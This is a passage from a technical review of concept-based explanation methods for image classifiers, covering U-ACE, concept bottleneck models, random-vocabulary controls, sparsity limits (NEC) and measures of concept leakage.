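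In practice, an irrelevant concept can still get a large weight, because the relevant concept's vector is noisy too. Suppose w is (1, 0), the measured vector of the relevant concept is (0.8, 0.6), and an irrelevant concept has the vector (0, 1). The only weights that reproduce the output are 1.25 for the relevant concept and −0.75 for the irrelevant one, which gets a large weight because it cancels the error in the relevant concept's vector. Each additional irrelevant concept gives the fit another way to cancel errors.

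### No relevant concept

For the opposite case, Piratla and colleagues take an output y = u · x and two concepts that have almost nothing to do with it. Both concept vectors consist mostly of v, which is perpendicular to u:

c₁ = (β₁u + (1 − β₁)v) · x

c₂ = (β₂u + (1 − β₂)v) · x

If β₁ = 0.02 and β₂ = 0.01, a sensible explanation would give both concepts weights near zero, but least squares gives them (1 − β₂)/(β₁ − β₂) = 99 and −(1 − β₁)/(β₁ − β₂) = −98. (The paper omits the minus sign from the second expression, although the preceding line of the derivation includes it.) With these weights, the concepts' u parts add up to 99 × 0.02 − 98 × 0.01 = 1, and their v parts to 99 × 0.98 − 98 × 0.99 = 0. The fit subtracts two almost identical scores and magnifies the tiny difference.

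This fit predicts the output perfectly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. It is also extremely sensitive to β₂. If β₂ were 0.03, the weights would be −97 and 98, and each concept would support the opposite decision. Proposition 3 gives U-ACE's approximate weights as half of each β's average value, divided by 1 + λσ². With averages of 0.02 and 0.01, the weights are at most 0.01 and 0.005.

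Piratla and colleagues also tried this on a small network trained to separate plain red and green images from plain blue and white ones. The vocabulary had four phrases, each naming one colour from each class. They compared U-ACE with two methods adapted from concept bottleneck models. Y-CBM fits CLIP's concept scores directly to the network's outputs. O-CBM adapts the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, so its concept scores come from the network's own activations.

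| Method | "red or blue" | "blue or red" | "blue or green" | "green or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-ACE | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O-CBM | −1.8 | −1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Y-CBM | −75.4 | 21.9 | −23.1 | −1.4 |

The rows are on different scales, but Y-CBM's weights for "red or blue" and "blue or red" have opposite signs, even though the phrases mean the same thing. In a linear explanation, both weights should be zero. The phrases still carry information when combined with others. Exactly one of "red or blue" and "green or blue" is true of a red or green image, while both are true of a blue image and neither is true of a white one. Together they determine the class, but a weighted sum can't express that rule.

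### How U-ACE works

U-ACE first estimates the error in each concept score. For concept k, it finds the direction in the explained model's last-layer activations whose scores across the probe images best match CLIP's. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores, cos α_k, is near 1 if the model encodes the concept much as CLIP does, and near 0 if no direction in the model corresponds to it.

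Let θ be the angle between CLIP's vectors for the phrase and for one image. The model's own score for that image should then lie somewhere between cos(θ + α_k) and cos(θ − α_k). The midpoint m and half-width s of this range are

m = cos θ cos α_k

s = sin θ sin α_k

and they serve as the concept score and its error. For an image with a CLIP similarity of 0.3, a concept with cos α_k = 0.9 gets a score of 0.27 ± 0.42, and one with cos α_k = 0.3 gets 0.09 ± 0.91. When CLIP similarities are low, sin θ is close to 1 for every image, so the error mostly reflects how well the model encodes the concept. It says much less about whether a particular picture is ambiguous.

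The next step averages s over the probe images, which gives one error ε_k per concept. These errors define a prior, meaning a distribution for the weights before the fit takes the model's outputs into account. The prior for each weight is normal, with mean 0 and variance λ/ε_k². Doubling a concept's error cuts this variance to a quarter, so the concept needs stronger evidence to get a large weight. (A larger λ here means less shrinkage, the reverse of its role in the propositions.)

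Because the prior is normal and the model linear, the posterior, which is the distribution of the weights given the outputs, has a closed form. Its covariance Σ and mean μ satisfy

Σ⁻¹ = βCCᵀ + λ⁻¹ diag(ε₁², …, ε_K²)

μ = βΣCY

where C holds the K scores for each of the N probe images, Y holds the model's N logits for the class, and β is the inverse of the noise variance in the logits. U-ACE sets β and λ by maximum likelihood on the probe images. The same μ minimises β‖Y − Cᵀw‖² plus the sum of ε_k²w_k²/λ over all concepts. The method is therefore a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) in which each concept has its own penalty. On a scene classifier, replacing this prior with that of a standard Bayesian regression moved the explanations about four times further from a reference built on human labels, so the separate penalties seem to matter.

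When comparing U-ACE with other methods, Piratla and colleagues divide each weight's posterior mean by its standard deviation. A squared penalty doesn't produce exact zeros, so U-ACE afterwards sets small weights to zero to shorten the explanation, using a threshold that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

### Cars, planes and a planted tag

The main controlled experiment uses photographs of cars and planes from STL-10, a standard image collection. Piratla and colleagues pasted a letter, U or Z, into the top-left corner of each picture. Cars received a Z with probability p and otherwise a U, while planes received a U with probability p and otherwise a Z. They trained three small networks, one each for p = 0, 0.5 and 1. When p is 0, every car has a U and every plane has a Z, so U should count in favour of "car". When p is 1, U should count against "car", and when p is 0.5, the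 letter is unrelated to the class.

The vocabulary had twelve concepts: seven car parts such as "headlights" and "wheels", three plane-related concepts ("wings", "landing gear" and "sky"), and the two tags. U-ACE and the other methods all passed this test because the importance they gave U for "car" fell as p rose.

The methods' results differed clearly only when Piratla and colleagues added animal names to the vocabulary. They measured the average rank of the original twelve concepts as the number of animals grew. U-ACE still ranked these concepts highly with 50 animals added, whereas O-CBM and Y-CBM ranked them steadily lower. U-ACE was again far more robust in a similar test that added fruit names to the colour vocabulary. The fruit names are a less convincing control, since CLIP could plausibly score "strawberry" higher for a plain red image than for a blue one.

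In both tests, the designers decided which concepts count as relevant. Their choice is reliable for the tags, because they controlled how the tags correlated with the class, but less reliable for the other ten concepts. When p is 0 or 1, the tag alone identifies the class, so a network could ignore wheels and wings. An explanation that ranked "wheels" below "lion" would then score poorly on this measure, even though it might be no less accurate.

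### Whether the comparison is fair to penalised methods

The propositions show what goes wrong under ordinary least squares, so they do not describe the two rival methods that did badly in the experiment. Y-CBM is a lasso, and O-CBM uses scikit-learn's logistic regression, which applies a penalty by default.

In the missing-concept example, an ℓ1 penalty works as well as U-ACE. The inner products of the two concept vectors with u are 0.02 and 0.01, so by the lasso's selection rule both weights are zero at any λ of 0.02 or more. A penalty can also exclude many irrelevant concepts if their scores are purely random. The largest of 50 independent normal draws is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 15,000 is about 4, so less than doubling the threshold compensates for a vocabulary 300 times larger. Real words are harder to exclude because their scores often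 correlate with those of relevant concepts.

The strength of the penalty matters, and it was not easy to choose. With scikit-learn's default setting, every weight in Y-CBM was zero, so Piratla and colleagues reduced α to 0.001. If they used the same value in the colour test, it was too weak to prevent weights like −75.4. On the scene classifier, a stronger penalty brought O-CBM level with U-ACE on one of two probe sets and close to it on the other, but O-CBM's explanations then differed much more between the two sets.

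The ranking rule may have hurt the lasso as well. Piratla and colleagues break ties alphabetically, and concepts with a weight of exactly zero are tied. If the lasso gives zero weight to both "wheels" and "alligator", "alligator" ranks higher, and each added animal that also gets zero weight and comes earlier in the alphabet pushes "wheels" further down. The experiment is good evidence that U-ACE beats these two methods at the settings used, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned lasso would do.

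A sparsity penalty can also be combined with a limit on false positives. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) give every concept a decoy, called a knockoff. The knockoff's scores have the same correlations with the other concepts but are generated without using the class labels. An ℓ1-penalised model is then fitted to the concepts and knockoffs together, and each concept's statistic W is the absolute size of its weight minus that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant concept, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false positives.

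For a target rate q, the method selects every concept with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold at which

(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −t) / (number of concepts with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If q is 0.2, ten concepts can pass when one has a W of −t or below. On average, at most a fifth of the selected concepts are then irrelevant, provided the knockoffs are good. (*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) also develops tests of concept importance that control the rate of false positives.)

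When Xu and colleagues applied this method to concepts learned in the standard way, it still selected more than 80 per cent of them. Under the guarantee, a concept counts as irrelevant only if its true regression weight is exactly zero, and nearly every learned concept carries a little information about the class. To get short explanations, they had to add an ℓ1 term when training the concepts themselves.

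### Incomplete vocabularies in concept bottleneck models

The tests so far cover explanations of networks that are already trained. In a concept bottleneck model, a gap in the vocabulary can also make the predictions worse. *Measuring What Matters* tests this with computer-drawn robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. A formula gives each robot a score based on its body parts and converts the score into the probability that the robot is a Glorp. A round head, a round body, a closed mouth, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 to the score, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but only six occur in the training images.

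The benchmark's "oracle" vocabulary has seven concepts, including one for whether the feet are pointy. Its "discovered" vocabulary is modelled on what annotators would list from looking at the images, so it replaces that concept with one concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training images, making twelve in all. In the test set, 40 per cent of the robots have feet of some other shape, so all six foot concepts are false for them.

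An ordinary network classified 88 per cent of the test robots correctly. After a simulated user with perfect knowledge corrected its concept scores, the standard bottleneck model reached 92 per cent with the oracle vocabulary but only 86 per cent with the discovered one. Almost all of the difference came from the robots with unlisted feet. With every concept corrected, the model classified 91 per cent of these robots correctly using the oracle vocabulary and 77 per cent using the discovered one. The discovered vocabulary was longer but did worse because it lacked the general concept, which correcting the scores of listed concepts can't add.

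Even the oracle vocabulary omits elbows, which affect the label. A model using every feature could reach 99 per cent accuracy. Without elbows, the formula gives a maximum of about 93 per cent, even though elbows have the smallest weight of any feature.

Three bottleneck designs failed to beat the ordinary network with the discovered vocabulary, even after perfect corrections. These designs let extra image information bypass the concepts, which could have made up for a missing one. One of them, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single number. A simple classifier trained on those vectors for robots with unlisted feet could tell pointy from flat at least 99 per cent of the time. When the same kind of classifier was trained on robots with familiar feet, it was 30 to 90 per cent accurate on the unlisted ones over four training runs. The vectors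 contained the information, but in a form that training on familiar feet did not teach the model to use.

The benchmark also includes machine-generated vocabularies, for which it uses the label-free bottleneck model of Oikarinen and colleagues instead of the standard one. With twelve concepts written by a language model, perfect corrections lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 73 to 64 per cent, which is a sign of leakage.

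The effect of a missing concept also depends on whether listed concepts can stand in for it, as "cushion" might for an unlisted "bed". *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses synthetic data to separate these cases. Each dataset has five labelled concepts and some hidden ones, which may be correlated with the labelled concepts or independent of them. A parameter controls how much each group contributes to the outcome, so a researcher can vary the influence of the hidden concepts while holding the correlations fixed.

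A concept can also be missed when its name is in the vocabulary, if the scoring model matches the feature to a different word. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test with eight pairs of planted visual features. For two pairs, empty against filled shapes and striped against solid ones, the expected names were not significantly important, but "loops" and "spots" worked for the first pair, and "bars" and "cube" for the second. Choosing the names after seeing which ones score well makes the test easier to pass, and an analyst who doesn't know what was planted can't choose them that way.

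### From planted features to natural photographs

With natural photographs, nobody knows beforehand which features a model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a bird classifier may rely on the background, so an outline of the bird is not a correct answer for judging a heatmap explanation. Planting a feature in the images helps only if the model comes to depend on it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. To test whether a model depends on a part, researchers can change it and see whether the model's output changes.

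Planted tests also tend to use irrelevant concepts that are easy to rule out, such as "echidna", since hardly any photograph of a car or plane contains one. In ordinary photographs, the harder concepts are those that appear with the class whether or not the model uses them, such as "sky" for planes. Piratla and colleagues counted "sky" as a relevant concept.

Deleting concept labels from a dataset of real photographs gives a more natural test of missing concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cuts a bird dataset from 112 concepts to 22 and an animal dataset from 85 to 9. The researcher then knows which concepts are missing, but still doesn't know which of the remaining ones a given network relies on.

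Piratla and colleagues' results on bird photographs suggest that a method can do much worse on natural images than on planted features. They explained a classifier of 200 species using the 112 attributes from Koh and colleagues, and compared each method's top concepts with a reference list from a lasso fitted to human labels. U-ACE's top ten shared 1.34 concepts with the reference on average, compared with 1.02 for Y-CBM, 1.18 for O-CBM and 1.68 for TCAV, which had the advantage of labelled examples of each concept. Two random lists of ten from 112 would share about 0.9. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference, because bird attributes are strongly correlated and a lasso's choice among correlated concepts is unstable. Even so, U-ACE's lead over Y-CBM and O-CBM was small here, whereas it led clearly in the planted tests.

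## Tests with meaningless vocabularies

Even when nobody knows the right concepts, an analyst can test a vocabulary by comparing it with a meaningless one. The analyst replaces the concept vectors with random vectors, or the concept names with random words, refits the rest of the model and measures its accuracy again. If accuracy hardly changes, the original accuracy is not evidence that the meanings of the concepts mattered.

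An early version of this test had no concept bottleneck. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a waffle". Accuracy rises a little if a language model adds descriptions such as "which has a round shape" and the classifier averages the similarities over several of these sentences. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 57.34 per cent with plain prompts, 58.56 with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57 with the random strings. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over many versions of a prompt, whatever the extra words mean. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching GPT-3 description for each class. Adding a general category such as "food"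 or "bird" raised the accuracy of plain prompts to 58.96 per cent, so meaning did help at a coarser level.

All of these prompts kept the class name, so even the nonsense versions contained the most important word. A bottleneck model with random concepts has no class names among its concepts, so its accuracy must have a different explanation.

### Why random directions can be enough

Suppose an embedding z has d entries. A bottleneck model computes k concept scores, each the inner product of z with a concept vector, and the final layer adds them up with one weight per concept and class. Each class score is then the inner product of z with a weighted sum of the concept vectors, plus a constant. A linear classifier on the embedding computes w · z + b for each class, so the bottleneck model can match it exactly whenever each w is a weighted sum of the concept vectors. If d of the concept vectors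 are linearly independent, any w is such a sum. A set of d vectors drawn independently from a normal distribution is linearly independent with probability 1.

Suppose a classifier in two dimensions uses only the first entry of z, so w = (1, 0). Someone draws the vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1) at random and names them "kayak" and "parsnip". A third of their sum is (1, 0), which equals w. For the image z = (0.8, 0.6), the scores are 2.2 for kayak and 0.2 for parsnip, and a third of their total is 0.8, the same as the classifier's output. The explanation attributes the decision to kayaks and parsnips, yet it matches the classifier on every image.

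Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for vocabularies with fewer than d concepts. They draw k concept vectors from a standard normal distribution and choose the best possible final-layer weights. The average squared difference between the bottleneck's output and the linear classifier's is then at most

V(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where V is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The k vectors span a random subspace, which on average contains k/d of the squared length of any fixed w. No choice of weights can recover the rest, and V limits how much the missing part can change the output. The bound is loose when embeddings vary mainly along a few directions, because it treats every direction as if it had variance V.

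Except for the averaging over random draws, the same argument applies to meaningful vocabularies. A list of several thousand sensible phrases will normally include 512 with linearly independent CLIP vectors, so a model that uses the list with an unrestricted final layer can also reproduce any linear classifier on a 512-entry embedding. The model's accuracy then reflects the quality of the embedding. All the class information in a random vector's score is leakage, because none of it comes from the concept the vector is named after.

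### Random phrases on CIFAR-10

In practice, far fewer than d random concepts can be enough. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each concept was a phrase of one to five words drawn at random from a list of about 500,000. They embedded the phrases with a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 entries, then trained a final layer on the resulting scores.

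They compared this flat model with their own hierarchical model, which arranges the classes in a tree by clustering their average image embeddings. The tree had four branching points. The first might separate animals from vehicles, and later ones make finer distinctions. Each branching point has its own share of the concepts and uses only those to assign probabilities to its branches. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned constant.

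| Random phrases in total | Flat model, accuracy (%) | Hierarchical model, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| 32 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 89.8 | 76.0 |
| 128 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| 512 | 92.6 | 90.4 |

A linear classifier on the embeddings reached about 94.6 per cent accuracy. The flat model came within five points of that with 64 phrases, an eighth of the number needed to copy the linear classifier exactly. The flat model only has to rank the right class first out of ten to be correct, which is easier than matching every class score. With 512 phrases an exact copy should be possible, but the flat model was still two points behind. CLIP's text vectors cluster together, so the required weights may be very large, and training may not have reached them.

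The hierarchical model needs more phrases because it divides them among its branching points, each of which has a separate problem to solve. When Wang and Paschke gave each branching point as many phrases as the whole flat model had, the two models had similar accuracy. With 60 phrases in total, a tree with one branching point was 88.4 per cent accurate, and a tree with nine was 54.1 per cent.

They also ran both models with meaningful concepts from LaBo, an earlier bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model. On CIFAR-10 with 60 concepts, the flat model was 90.9 per cent accurate with LaBo's concepts and 89.2 per cent with random phrases, a difference of 1.7 points. On the 200 bird species with 400 concepts, the corresponding figures were 65.1 and 52.2 per cent.

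The hierarchical model had a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, with 91.6 per cent accuracy for sensible concepts and 76.5 per cent for random phrases. Wang and Paschke present this as evidence of greater reliance on meaning, but some of the gap probably comes from how they selected the concepts. They used a lasso to pick the sensible concepts that best predicted the classes, but drew the random phrases without this step. In a separate comparison, picking at random from the sensible candidates gave an accuracy of only 81.3 per cent. If that comparison used the same number of concepts, selection accounts for about ten of the fifteen points and meaning for about five. A fairer control would use the same lasso to choose from a large pool of random phrases.

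A sparsity penalty makes random phrases much less useful. Wang and Paschke applied an elastic net penalty, mostly ℓ1, to the flat model with 60 random phrases. Accuracy fell from 84.5 per cent at λ = 0.1 to 70.0 per cent at 0.5 and 37.3 per cent at 0.8. With sensible concepts and λ = 0.8, a flat model was 85.9 per cent accurate and used an average of five concepts per class. The two experiments mixed the ℓ1 and squared penalties in slightly different proportions, but that can hardly explain a gap of nearly fifty points.

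### Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts

Because random concepts do so well without a limit, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing bottleneck models only at the same number of effective concepts, or NEC. This is the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes).

In a dense final layer, NEC equals the size of the vocabulary. To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a penalty strong enough to make the layer very sparse, then lower the penalty in steps. They take the set of weights whose NEC is closest to the target and delete the smallest weights until the NEC matches exactly.

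Their own model, VLG-CBM, is designed to tie each concept score to something visible in the image. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector searches every training image of that class for them and draws a box around each one it finds. The method drops concepts that never get a confident box and uses the boxes to label images for training the concept scores. On bird images with human annotations, about 72 per cent of the detector's positive labels were right, and it found about 97 per cent of the concepts present.

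The table gives accuracies in per cent at an NEC of 5. The label-free model is by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the random model has an untrained concept layer.

| Dataset and image network | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
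| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

The random model's accuracy on ImageNet rises from its level at an NEC of 5 to 39.6 per cent with CLIP and 62.0 per cent with ResNet-50 when averaged over NEC values from 5 to 30. VLG-CBM gains much less on ImageNet, about 3 points with CLIP and less than 1 with ResNet-50, although its average on birds with CLIP is nearly 6 points above its result at an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues take the random model's low accuracy at an NEC of 5 as a sign that leakage is under control.

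The last row doesn't fit that reading, because random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points and came within 8 points of the ordinary network's 76.7 per cent accuracy. They probably did so well because this ResNet-18 had already learned to classify the same bird species. Its features separate the species so well that almost any direction through them carries information about the class. An NEC of 5 can therefore be strict for one network and lenient for another, so the random control has to be rerun for each.

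Vocabulary size also matters at a fixed NEC, because NEC limits the number of weights per class but not which concepts get them. With 512 random concepts, there are about 290 billion possible sets of five. In a 512-dimensional embedding, five arbitrary random directions capture about 1 per cent of the squared length of a classifier's weight vector, while the best-matching five out of 512 capture roughly 8 per cent. A larger random vocabulary should therefore give better accuracy at the same NEC, so a fair control needs as many random concepts as the real vocabulary has.

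Showing readers only the five largest weights of a denser model is no substitute for fitting the model with a limit on the number of weights, because many predictions can depend on concepts outside the top five. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five weights per class in the bird models, 49 per cent of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81 per cent of LaBo's.

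### A random dictionary for SpLiCE

One might expect SpLiCE to do badly with random vectors because it already has a sparsity penalty. Bhalla and colleagues replaced its 15,000 concept vectors with the same number of random vectors of length 1 and fitted images as before. They compared the rebuilt embeddings with the originals, then used the rebuilt ones for zero-shot classification, which chooses the class whose text description is most similar to the image embedding.

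The real vocabulary gave clearly better zero-shot accuracy than the random one, but its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embedding in cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings also contain non-semantic information that can't be reconstructed from words, which lowers the cosine similarity without much effect on classification.

The large number of vectors also helps the random dictionary reconstruct embeddings. In 512 dimensions, a combination of the ten best matches among 15,000 random directions has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 with any given vector by chance. These directions rebuild an arbitrary part of the embedding, while words tend to rebuild the part that text descriptions also use. An analyst who checked only the reconstruction could wrongly conclude that the choice of vocabulary makes no difference.

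### Incomplete vocabularies and measures of leakage

A random control shows how accurate a model can be without meaningful concepts. It doesn't show how much leakage there is in a model trained on real ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define that quantity as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the class, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's concept scores. H is entropy, here the uncertainty that remains about the class. To estimate the difference, they train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the scores. Leakage is the amount by which the scores reduce the average log loss.

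If the true concepts contain everything the image can reveal about the class, the scores can add nothing and leakage is zero. If the vocabulary is incomplete, training that rewards correct classes also rewards encoding the missing information in the scores of the listed concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour under the microscope, including its grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the information about spread, so the recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to grade.

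Makonnen and colleagues tested their leakage measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how many input features the true concepts drew on. Other features affected the class and also leaked into the scores. As the concepts covered more features, the estimated leakage fell in nearly every setting. Since the leak was built into the data, this result mainly validates the estimator. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

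The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, which Makonnen and colleagues attribute to the smaller bottleneck's limited capacity. The number of concepts also enters the formula that generates the classes in their simulation, so using 50 concepts is not the same as deleting 150 from a list of 200. The result is compatible with the theorem on random concepts, in which a longer list lets more class information through, because adding a relevant concept reduces the information left over, while adding any score at all provides another route for what remains.

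Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive when the model's score for a concept reveals more about the class than the true concept does. A companion measure does the same for information about other concepts.

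They compared these measures with how a model's accuracy changes when all its concept scores are replaced with their true values. In one pair of models trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both predicted the concepts and the class almost perfectly. When the true values were inserted, one model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below a final layer trained on the true concepts. The second model had been trained with a tenth as much weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

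CTL measures each concept separately, so it can miss information that appears only when scores are combined, as with "kayak" and "parsnip". Both papers' measures also need true labels for every concept. Nobody has these labels for SpLiCE's 15,000 words, but the random control doesn't need them.

### Whether a sparsity limit restores meaning

A low NEC doesn't guarantee meaningful explanations, even though random concepts usually lose a lot of accuracy there. A tight limit reduces the number of scores through which class information can reach each decision, but a single score can carry much of that information. In a toy example from Parisini and colleagues, the class is positive if either of two concepts is present. When training put little weight on the concepts, the model's scores for the first concept were distributed more like the class than like the concept. An explanation with one active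 concept could therefore leak almost all the class information. The limit is more effective when the scores come from fixed CLIP vectors, because training can't change what each score contains.

Very short explanations can also include wrong concepts. Srivastava and colleagues refitted the earlier models at an NEC of 5 and still found inaccurate and unhelpful concepts. For one bird photograph, LaBo's five concepts included a "series of high, thin 'peeps'", a sound that a photograph cannot show. The hierarchical model of Wang and Paschke correctly recognised a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, but one of its most active concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", possibly because of the word "clean".

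Accuracy can't reveal such mistakes at any NEC, because the final layer uses only the scores, not the names. Shuffling all the names after training would change neither accuracy nor NEC. Finding these mistakes requires comparing the names with what is in the picture, as concept precision does.

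## Experiments that change the vocabulary or the probe images

An analyst usually chooses between several sensible concept vocabularies, and often between several sets of probe images for estimating the explanation. Researchers have tested both choices, but most of the vocabulary experiments measure how well a model performs with each vocabulary and don't show whether the explanations still contain the same concepts.

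### Swapping SpLiCE's word list

Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary for SpLiCE from MSCOCO captions, using the same procedure as for LAION. They took the 5,000 and the 10,000 most common words from each source and decomposed images from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 everyday classes. With 10,000 words, the two sources gave almost identical zero-shot accuracy, and the rebuilt embeddings were equally close to the originals. With 5,000 words, the reconstructions were just as good, but zero-shot accuracy was lower. A shorter list can therefore lose words that separate the classes without making the reconstructions visibly worse.

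This is a mild test because both lists consist of common words from image captions, so they probably share most of the words relevant to photographs of apples, bicycles and bears.

Bhalla and colleagues saw a bigger effect when they made a bigger change, switching to a vocabulary that a language model had written for earlier bottleneck models. Zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction both became significantly worse. They conclude that a large vocabulary not designed for a particular task is essential to SpLiCE's performance. But language-model lists of this kind usually have a few thousand phrases at most, compared with SpLiCE's 15,000, and their makers typically remove any phrase that resembles a class name. SpLiCE's list has no such filter, so it presumably contains class names such as "apple" and "bicycle". Any vocabulary that contains the class names has an advantage in zero-shot classification,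 which relies on them.

Bhalla and colleagues saw this advantage on ImageNet. Many of its classes are animal species that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

SpLiCE describes an embedding, so if CLIP has encoded a bird as a red-breasted merganser, the species name is an accurate description and would make a good tag for the photograph. But the name is circular as a reason for classifying the photograph as a merganser. It could also displace "duck" or "red beak", as "lemon" displaced "fruit". Without the class names in its vocabulary, SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which at least indicate the coat, build and colour. Adding "curly-coated retriever" would probably improve accuracy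 but make the explanation less informative.

Filtering can also fail to keep class names out of the vocabulary. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed every concept whose text embedding was too similar to that of a class name, but "a sign that says barbershop" remained. Their model wrongly labelled one photograph "barbershop" because this concept was strongly active, although the photograph showed no such sign.

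### Adding and removing concepts

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, varied the size of the vocabulary for a method called EZPC. Each concept has a vector a_j, which starts as CLIP's vector for the phrase and changes during training. For an image vector v and the text vector t of a class name, the class score is

Σ_j (v · a_j)(t · a_j).

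Each term is one concept's contribution, which is large when both the image and the class name match the concept. Training rewards class scores that agree with CLIP's own scores, v · t, and penalises vectors that move away from their phrases.

Ozdemir and colleagues drew random subsets from 4,751 concept phrases that Oikarinen and colleagues had generated for ImageNet. They trained EZPC three times at each subset size and measured how often it predicted the same class as CLIP on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Agreement was 69 per cent with 250 concepts, 81 per cent with 500, 89 per cent with 1,000 and 92 per cent with 2,000. It reached 93 per cent with 3,000 and was the same with the full list.

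Some of this increase probably comes from the number of concepts rather than the meaning of the phrases. If A is the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, EZPC replaces CLIP's v · t with v · (AAᵀt). The two can agree for every possible image and text only if AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which requires at least as many concepts as the embedding has entries (1,024 for the CLIP model in this experiment). An exact match is therefore impossible with 250 concepts, whatever the phrases are, and agreement levels off once the vocabulary is larger than 1,024. A run that started from random vectors would show how much of the increase comes from the number of vectors alone.

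Another result, from Ozdemir and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. EZPC was as accurate as CLIP when they removed the penalty that ties the vectors to their phrases, but its accuracy was about 1 per cent when they used the phrase vectors without any training.

Shi and colleagues varied both which concepts they kept and how many. Their model has one concept layer for images and another for text. To score a class, it multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class name's score for the same concept, then adds the five largest products. They ranked the concepts by the text layer's average response to the class names, kept the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. They then retrained it with random subsets of equal size.

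| Dataset | Number of concepts | Ranked subset, accuracy (%) | Random subset, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.3 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.5 | 74.6 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 80.9 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet | 4,751 (all) | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| 200 bird species | 50 | 38.6 | 10.9 |
| 200 bird species | 100 | 48.1 | 24.3 |
| 200 bird species | 200 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
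| 200 bird species | 300 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| 200 bird species | 370 (all) | 76.5 | 76.5 |

On ImageNet, the choice of concepts matters when the vocabulary is small, but hardly anything changes beyond 2,000 concepts. Shi and colleagues also deleted concepts from the finished model without retraining it, and with the top 2,000 left it was as accurate as with all 4,751. On birds, reducing the list from 370 concepts to 300 lowered accuracy by four to six points. Two species of sparrow may differ in a single marking, so a bird vocabulary has less redundancy than one for distinguishing ImageNet classes such as fire engines and teapots.

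The bird results also reflect a shortage of training labels. Shi and colleagues used an object detector to mark which concepts appear in each training image. With 50 concepts, 45 per cent of the bird images contained at least one concept from the ranked subset, but only 23 per cent contained one from the random subset. With 200 concepts, the random subset covered 85 per cent of the images and the ranked subset 83 per cent, and the random subset gave the more accurate model. A small vocabulary can therefore do badly because the concept layer has too few examples to learn from, even if the words themselves are adequate.

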